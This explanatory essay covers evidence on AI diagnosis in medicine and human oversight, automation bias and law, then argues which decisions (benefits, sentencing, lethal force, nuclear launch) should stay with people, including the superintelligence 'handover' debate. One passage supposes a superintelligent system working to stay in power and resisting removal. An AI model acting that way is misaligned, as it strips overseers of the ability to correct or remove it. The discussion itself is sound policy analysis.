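Most of the diagnostic skill came from the general model, o3, which on its own got 78.6% of the cases right at an average cost of $7,850. The panel raised its accuracy to 81.9% and cut the cost to $4,735. Weaker models gained more from the panel. MAI-DxO's success is therefore a good argument for giving AI a narrow job, but not for building systems that know only medicine.

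### The October 2026 study

Microsoft published newer results in *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83% of the difficult cases right. Doctors got 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%.

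Doctors in the 2025 test had to work from memory and scored 20%. Letting doctors use references answered an obvious objection to that test, but they still worked alone, and Microsoft did not compare MAI-DxO with teams of specialists. A general doctor who saw one of these cases in a hospital would probably refer the patient to a specialist.

Written cases also leave out part of a doctor's job, because somebody has already examined the patient, noticed what mattered and written it down. As Nori and colleagues acknowledge, none of the journal's patients were healthy, so the cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a healthy person with a disease.

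False alarms can make a system nearly useless in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on doctors and AI, describes a narrow program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors hadn't realised how badly it performed, because each saw its alerts one patient at a time.

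A study published in spring 2026 came closer to real practice by using emergency patients' records. An OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases and doctors in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The model received only text, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) points out, while a doctor at the bedside can also use images, sounds and the patient's manner.

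Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at a Boston hospital, where patients will talk to it and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. The test will cover triage in emergency waiting rooms, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). Many people in waiting rooms have nothing seriously wrong, so the test should give the first useful evidence about false alarms.

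### Doctors with an AI adviser

Doctors who consult a model can still be less accurate than the model alone. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases to diagnose. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Their median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76%, compared with 74% for the doctors without GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial was small, and its results are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of eight points. It also didn't show why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The result fits the pooled experiments, in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

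Later trials have been more encouraging. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes one in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients, such as which treatment to give. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about two minutes to each case.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested AI advice given to doctors during consultations. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In about half of them, a second AI system listened and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to perform. Doctors could then submit up to three diagnoses.

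The doctors included the right diagnosis among their answers 74.6% of the time with the AI's help and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right 57% of the time with the AI and 47.8% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations took about 11% longer with the AI.

These results probably overstate the benefit in an ordinary clinic, because the researchers chose difficult cases and barred doctors from using other references, even when they worked without the AI. The study also lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the system, among its authors' affiliations.

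Cusacovich and colleagues also looked at consultations in which the AI's main suggestion was wrong. Doctors who could see the suggestion gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time. But doctors who couldn't see it gave that answer 38.8% of the time, presumably because the cases misled people and machines in similar ways. Without this second group, all 55.8% would have looked like automation bias. The 17-point difference suggests that some doctors followed bad advice, but the study was too small to confirm this.

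### When the advice is wrong

In the best-known experiment on bad advice in medicine, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. They showed the radiologists ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system, but the researchers had written them. The first ten were correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

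| Readers | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced readers were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The effect on overall accuracy depends on how often suggestions are wrong. With suggestions wrong in 30% of cases, as in the main part of the experiment, very experienced readers would get about 71% right overall. If they reacted the same way to a system that was wrong in 5% of cases, they would get about 80% right. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but it doesn't show how much harm a good system would do. The readings didn't affect any patient.

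An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

Training doctors about AI does not reliably keep its errors from misleading them. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. In one case, a woman had drooping eyelids and a blood test that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disorder of nerve signals to the muscles. The AI suggested a different disease and cited muscle test results that the doctors had not been given. Doctors who received AI advice with planted errors like this in three of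 six cases scored 73.3%, while those who received sound advice scored 84.9%. Because everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

The evidence on whether explaining an AI's predictions helps clinicians is mixed. Bihorac cites a 2023 study of 457 American clinicians whose accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to offset the drop.

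Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, got a better result when the AI explained its reasoning in writing. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with advice from GPT-4 in different forms. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When the advice was wrong, they followed it about 30% of the time, while radiologists who saw a ranked list of five diagnoses followed a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time.

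Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 itself was right more often when it reasoned step by step. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was equally good in every form, step-by-step reasoning made no significant difference. It still had an advantage in a statistical analysis of all the cases that controlled for whether the advice was right.

### Breast screening

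The MASAI trial in Sweden has produced the best evidence on AI in routine care. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In MASAI, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read the lower-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

Researchers randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. The final results, which Sánchez summarises, also count interval cancers, the ones that doctors discover between one screening and the next:

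| Result | With AI | Ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The small drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial is good evidence that AI did not cause a large increase.

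It is less certain how much the additional detections help patients. For every 100,000 women, screening with AI found about 140 more cancers, but only about 21 fewer cancers appeared before the next screening. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have gone unnoticed during that period. Some would have become dangerous later, so finding them early is valuable, but others might never have caused harm, and treating those was unnecessary. Both kinds count as successes in the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%. MASAI did not measure unnecessary treatment or deaths from breast cancer.

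At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial. The results support removing the second radiologist from lower-risk cases, but the trial did not test removing both.

### Skill when the AI is switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In a randomised trial of 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used AI, compared with 40.4% without it. Most of the gain was in small growths, and the trial did not measure later cancers.

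In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas less often in colonoscopies without AI after its use had become routine. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without it.

This may be the loss of skill that Bainbridge expected from automation. The doctors could have come to rely on the marks and searched less carefully when there were none. But the researchers did not randomly assign the procedures, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The study also can't show whether the decline lasted.

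If the loss is real, it matters most when the AI fails or a doctor moves to a hospital without AI. A hospital that always has working AI might still find more adenomas overall. Hospitals could protect against the loss by having doctors do some procedures without AI and tracking their results, much as Bainbridge suggested that operators regularly run a plant by hand.

### Trials in clinics

Two large trials have tested language models with real patients. In Kenya, researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients but are not doctors, to work with or without AI advice in 16 clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After statistical adjustment, the results were compatible with anything from a 45% cut in the odds of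 failure to an 8% rise. The researchers found no sign that the AI harmed patients.

Most of the 9,691 patients would have recovered either way, so even good advice could have improved the result only slightly. A trial that counted correct diagnoses might have found a benefit, but patients care more about recovering.

The other trial tested an AI used before the consultation. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals. A chatbot asked patients about their symptoms, suggested diagnoses and tests, and wrote a report for the specialist. Consultations then lasted 3.1 minutes on average instead of 4.4.

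Patients spent another 3.5 minutes with the chatbot, so the process saved the specialist's time but not theirs. Patients still reported that communicating with the doctor was easier. Tao and colleagues also checked whether specialists were copying the AI's conclusions. They trained a program to distinguish notes by doctors who had seen the chatbot's reports from notes by doctors who hadn't, and it did little better than chance. This is reassuring about automation bias, but it also means there is no sign that the reports improved the doctors' decisions.

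### AI that decides alone

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a system that screens for this damage without a doctor reading the images. A staff member photographs both eyes, and the system either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

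In the trial behind the decision, which included 900 people with diabetes, the system caught 87.2% of those with the eye disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. If 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease, the system would find 87 of them, miss 13 and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist. Those 84 lose some time, and most of the 13 have another chance at the next screening. The system also reaches people who would otherwise have had no eye examination.

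Automatic reporting of normal X-rays is harder to judge. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist when its confidence is high, and leaves the rest for radiologists. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested an AI system for this purpose on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It classified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays as abnormal and 28% of the normal ones as normal, so radiologists would have had about 8% fewer X-rays to read.

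Despite the 99.1% figure, about one in 13 of the system's "normal" reports would have been wrong, because it cleared 120 normal images and 10 abnormal ones, including one with a critical finding. The rate was this high partly because 72% of the patients had an abnormal X-ray. If only 20% had, and the system performed equally well, about one in 125 of its normal reports would be wrong. Judged against the same standard, the radiologists' original reports had recognised only 72% of abnormal images.

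AI has also begun to prescribe. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. The pilot excludes painkillers with a risk of addiction, drugs for attention disorders and injections. Patients answer questions about their health, and the software either renews the prescription or passes the request to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software handles that class by itself.

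Renewing a medicine that a doctor has already chosen is much safer than choosing a new one. But even if doctors found no serious mistakes in the first 250 cases, Utah could be 95% confident only that the true rate was below about 1.2%. Dangerous interactions between medicines may be much rarer than that, so the state needs to keep checking a sample of later cases.

Each of these systems does one job. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, estimate that covering all of diagnosis with such systems would take 50,000 to 150,000 of them, and that approved devices cover less than 1% of the field. They count patient groups, disease stages and types of equipment separately, although one system can often handle several. Such a system still needs testing on each, because one that works well on adults may fail on children.

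Toma and Yusupov also share Bainbridge's worry about leaving people with the hardest work and less practice. A trainee who never sees a normal X-ray may find it harder to recognise an abnormal one.

### What the law requires of a clinician

The law often requires a clinician even where AI might be able to do the job. In the United States, a qualified doctor must interpret every mammogram, so a clinic could not leave low-risk mammograms to AI even if a trial supported doing so. European Union law makes a practitioner responsible for each medical X-ray, including evaluating the result. Approval to sell a system such as ChestLink does not remove that responsibility, so a hospital that uses one still needs to decide who is responsible for the system's reports.

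The FDA has no general rule that a doctor must check every AI result, as its authorization of IDx-DR shows. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is exempt from FDA review if they can independently examine the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. The exemption relies on clinicians actually examining that basis, but the experiments with planted errors suggest that many won't.

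Prescribing normally requires a licensed professional, and Utah had to suspend some of its rules to allow the pilot. A bill introduced in Congress in January 2025 would let AI count as a prescriber if the state allowed it and the FDA had authorised the system.

Laws on the use of AI in health insurance mostly restrict denials of care. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or other qualified professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Insurers can still use AI to approve care. Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials individually since July 2026. These laws sensibly require human review when a mistake would leave a patient without treatment, but a doctor can still sign a denial without reviewing the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected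 more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

Sánchez points out that a doctor who uses AI might be liable for following a wrong recommendation, but also for rejecting a right one. Courts usually judge negligence by what competent doctors customarily do, and there is no settled custom for using AI. By September 2026, the body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. If doctors recorded why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, the records would help them defend themselves and help hospitals see where doctors and the AI disagree.

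When AI decides alone, it makes little sense to hold a doctor responsible for a result the doctor never saw. The maker of IDx-DR has accepted liability for the system's errors when clinics use it as intended. This liability gives the company a financial reason to keep testing the system.

### Which cases can go without review

The argument for ending human review of every case is strongest when researchers have tested the AI alone on the same decision, its mistakes are unlikely to be disastrous, and it refers cases it can't handle to a person. Screening for diabetic eye disease meets all three conditions. Clinics should still check a random sample of the patients the AI clears, in case a new camera or a different group of patients makes it less accurate.

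In breast screening, the evidence supports using one radiologist instead of two for lower-risk mammograms. Removing the remaining radiologist would need a separate trial, which should follow women until their next screening to count missed cancers. Automatic reporting of normal chest X-rays also needs trials in ordinary use, and is most promising where few patients have anything wrong. Repeat prescriptions for stable patients are also good candidates for automation, but Utah's pilot has to show how often the software misses a dangerous change in a patient's health.

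The evidence does not yet support letting AI make open-ended diagnoses alone, despite MAI-DxO's scores. A patient with chest pain may have a pulled muscle or a heart attack, and wrongly sending the patient home can be fatal. Nobody has shown how often MAI-DxO would make that mistake with real patients, many of whom have nothing serious.

Hospitals still have reason to consider a system that outscores general doctors by more than 30 points. A hospital could have the doctor and the AI each record a diagnosis before seeing the other's, then send disagreements to a specialist. Those cases would also show whether the doctor or the AI was right more often. This arrangement would not catch mistakes that both make, which may be common if the same symptoms mislead both. Where no doctor is available, even an imperfect AI diagnosis may be better than none.

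## Whether some decisions should stay with people however accurate machines become

If people stay in charge only to catch mistakes, their role should end once machines make fewer mistakes than people do. Four other arguments for keeping people in charge don't depend on accuracy. They concern who answers for a decision, whether those affected can contest it, who chooses between competing values, and whether the public can remove those in power. These arguments are good, but they don't always require a person to approve each decision. An appeal can be enough when an agency refuses a benefit, but not when a government imprisons or kills someone, or launches nuclear weapons.

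### Arguments that do not rest on accuracy

When a decision does serious harm, somebody should have to explain it, take the blame and make amends. A machine can't do this, because it has no money, career or freedom to lose, so a person should make the decision. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied this reasoning to weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon commits a war crime, he argued, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, since neither chose the target, and pointless to blame the machine.

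But people can answer for decisions they don't make. The maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR accepts liability for its errors, and a law could make a minister responsible for every claim a benefits program refuses. Adding a reviewer can weaken accountability if the reviewer becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The argument from accountability still holds in a narrower form. Compensation suits mistakes that money can repair, but when a government deliberately imprisons or kills someone, a person should have judged that this individual's case justified it and be ready to defend that judgement.

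People affected by a decision should also be able to challenge it before a person. This argument assumes that they are entitled to a hearing, and that a hearing is worthwhile only if whoever conducts it can understand an unexpected reason and has the authority to change the result. A machine might meet both conditions. It could also hear an appeal immediately and in the appellant's language, whereas people often wait months for a tribunal.

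However, an appellant may object to the rule itself, as happened with Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. It took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so the agency would demand money back. The arithmetic was accurate but the method was unlawful, and a machine applying the same rule would have rejected every appeal. Human tribunal members ruled against the method in 2017, but the government kept using it for two more years and pursued more than 400,000 people. Appeals therefore protect people only if the rulings can change the system.

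Some decisions depend on values that no data can settle. Suppose a court has to decide whether to jail a defendant before trial, and a machine gives the exact probability *p* that the defendant would commit a serious crime if released. The court still has to decide how many people it is willing to jail unnecessarily to prevent one crime. If that number is *r*, jail is justified when

*p* ≥ 1 / (1 + *r*)

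If *p* is 20%, jailing 100 such defendants prevents 20 crimes and jails 80 people unnecessarily, or four for each crime prevented. Two judges who trust the machine completely can still disagree about whether to do this. A judge who accepts four unnecessary jailings to prevent one crime would jail them all, while a judge who accepts only one would release anyone with a *p* below 50%.

Legislators could choose *r* once and let the machine apply it, which would be more consistent than leaving the choice to hundreds of judges. People can settle many values in advance, but some cases raise considerations that nobody weighed beforehand, such as a defendant who is the only carer for a disabled child. A machine might also predict which *r* most citizens would choose. But predicting a choice doesn't give anyone the right to make it, just as forecasting every election perfectly wouldn't entitle a pollster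 to appoint the government.

The remaining argument is that power should stay with people whom others can remove, because rulers who can't lose their positions have little reason to serve the people they rule. In *Bureaucrats rule the world, not leaders*, the philosopher Sandy Berkovski similarly argues that elections can remove a bad leader peacefully, though they can't pick a wise one. But elections still leave much of the real power with unelected officials, Berkovski adds, because leaders know only what their officials tell them. A machine might even be easier to remove than a judge appointed for life, because an operator can switch it off.

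That is true only while people can manage without the machine. If an agency has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work, nobody will dare to switch the machine off. Berkovski thinks real control has to come from officials checking one another. Machines could also check one another if they didn't share the same faults, but a superintelligent system that worked to stay in power could be much harder to remove than any official.

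### When approval, veto or appeal is enough

A person can approve a decision before it takes effect, veto it within a set time, or hear an appeal afterwards. How well each of these works depends on the decision:

| Decision | Appeal | Veto | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a public benefit | Enough if existing payments continue meanwhile | Adds little to a good appeal | Enough, but slow |
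| Criminal sentence | Too late for time already served | Too easy to leave unused | Enough if the judge hears the defendant and decides independently |
| Lethal force | Impossible for the dead | Enough against missiles, but not against people | Enough if someone has time to judge the target |
| Nuclear launch | Impossible | Unsafe, because silence would permit a launch | Necessary, but one person's approval may not be enough |

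### Refusing a public benefit

A government can usually pay a wrongly refused benefit later, although someone could lose their home if the delay is long. An appeal is therefore enough if the claimant gets a clear reason, can easily reach a person and keeps any existing payments during the appeal. Requiring an official to approve every refusal would add delay and, judging by the experiments on oversight, possibly errors.

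Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person gives explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits agency can therefore automate refusals if a law permits it and includes suitable safeguards for claimants.

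In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score is an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. This makes it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by arguing that a score is only advice or by having an employee rubber-stamp the result.

Article 14 of the AI Act sets design requirements for high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess benefit claims. Makers must ensure that a person can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, ignore or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. Organisations that use these systems must appoint overseers with the necessary training and authority.

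Article 14 doesn't generally require anyone to approve each decision. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on CCTV, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14's duties don't start until December 2027 for systems that assess benefit claims. Until then, claimants have to rely on Article 22 and national law.

### Criminal sentences

Sentencing has no correct answer to measure a machine against. Developers can check a prediction that someone will reoffend, but not whether four years is a fair punishment. After hearing from the defendant, a judge has to weigh what that person deserves, public safety and the chance of reform.

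The strongest argument for automating sentencing is that judges give different sentences for similar crimes. A program could reduce this variation by showing judges the usual range and prompting them to explain any departure from it. Judges should settle on a provisional sentence before seeing the range, so that they don't approve the program's output without weighing the case themselves.

Even when a judge makes the final decision, a defendant may be unable to contest the evidence behind it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. Eric Loomis, who received six years in prison, could not examine how COMPAS had calculated his score because its maker treated the method as a trade secret.

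Under the AI Act, systems that help judges interpret and apply the law are high-risk. Its preamble, which is not binding by itself, adds that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

### Lethal force

All four arguments apply to killing in war. A commander has to weigh civilian lives against a military aim, which is a choice between values. A target may try to surrender, which is a kind of appeal to whoever holds the weapon. So when the target is a person, a human should approve the attack, with enough time and information to judge it.

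Giving people a veto, rather than requiring their approval before each shot, is easier to defend when a ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles. The missiles have nobody aboard, and one flying at 900 metres a second covers 18 kilometres in 20 seconds, so waiting for approval could kill the ship's crew.

An army that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't, and an accurate weapon may kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers would. Anyone who insists on approval has to accept that more people could die as a result. One compromise is for a commander to approve a limited attack, such as on tanks in a particular valley for the next hour, and to answer for everything the weapons do there. The commander decides less as the area grows and the time lengthens.

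US policy allows such compromises. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require anyone to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against fast attacks. The AI Act does not cover military systems.

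### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US defence department fought over who should set limits on military AI. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute from the court's opinion. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused the day before. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

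Anthropic sued, with mixed results. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down a parallel designation under a different law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the original designation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation.

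In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

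Anthropic said it objected to autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough to use in them safely. That objection would no longer apply if models improved enough. Its objection to domestic surveillance would remain however accurate models became, because it considers such surveillance a violation of fundamental rights.

The argument that power should be removable partly favours the Pentagon, because voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. But refusing to sell a product for one use is not the same as governing. Congress could settle the question by limiting autonomous weapons by law, which would bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers.

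### Nuclear launch

Giving people only a veto over a nuclear launch is unsafe, because the launch would go ahead if a message were lost or the officer were dead. People usually argue for requiring human approval by pointing to false alarms. On 26 September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false.

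A perfect sensor would remove that reason for human approval, but not every reason. Even if a warning were certainly true, somebody would still have to decide whether to kill millions of people in retaliation for an attack it was too late to prevent, and that decision is a choice between values.

An enemy might be tempted to attack if it thought it could strike too quickly for anyone to approve a response. Governments can deal with this danger by giving leaders more time. Submarines hidden at sea would probably survive a first strike, so surviving leaders could take hours to decide how to respond.

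Approval by one person still doesn't satisfy the argument about removable power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and nobody could vote the president out in the minutes available. This is a good reason to require a second official's consent, at least before a first strike.

Several nuclear powers have made political commitments on human control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people involved in all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither statement. In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

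These commitments don't ban AI from analysing warnings or recommending a response. A president with ten minutes to decide and a single recommendation might approve it much as a hurried official approves a program's decision to refuse someone benefits.

### The argument over superintelligence

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether people should hand over many more decisions once AI far surpasses them. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had attacked the idea in a Harvard lecture in October. He said there was a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably take over the running of society, and that people accept it because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Teslo (2026), in *Handing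 over humanity*, quotes someone building AI at a large laboratory who did not want AI to rule humanity but said, "I cannot see any other option".

Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (25 November 2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person. Supporters compare handing over authority to switching to driverless cars once they are safer than human drivers.

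Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Amodei also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge". By contrast, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

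Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). Altman had also used the words "terrible idea" about a gradual handover.

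Amodei had more mixed views about letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, because he thought it could save many lives. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) also reports his complaint that rivals repeat slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products.

The comparison with driverless cars works for tasks where people agree on what counts as success, such as arriving unhurt, but not for setting taxes or dividing wealth, where people disagree about the goal. Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance is therefore sensible, although some of his own ideas blur it. In a 2024 essay he suggested one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought "makes sense to reward in humans". Those systems would be governing, even if they derived their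 judgements from human values.

His complaint about rivals is partly fair, since OpenAI and Meta also sell agents that act by themselves. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because OpenAI has proposed a measure of progress, but its promise is weak because the limit can keep moving.

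A handover could also happen without anyone choosing it, if companies run by AI outcompeted those run by people. Ball admitted that in that case "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". In *AI #197*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) opposes a handover but thinks the known alternatives look even worse once someone has built superintelligence. He concludes that saying a handover is not the plan does not amount to having a plan.

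People could also keep formal control without understanding what they control. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that humans will "have no idea what is happening anymore". In that situation, voters could still remove a government but wouldn't know when they should.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

An international agreement could reduce the competitive pressure to hand over control, because companies in every participating country would face the same limits. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office explains that he is especially worried about AI that improves itself without human direction. Britain's AI Security Institute had warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations",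 according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
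- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Being able to step in amounts to a veto, which may be the most a general rule can demand, since it would have to cover both chatbots and power stations. But a veto is not enough for decisions to kill people or launch nuclear weapons, and the four guardrails don't reserve any decision for a person. Governments could add a short list of decisions that always need a person's approval. Nuclear launch would be the easiest to include, because the United States, China, Britain and France have already endorsed human control of it. Russia, also in the G20, would be harder to persuade.
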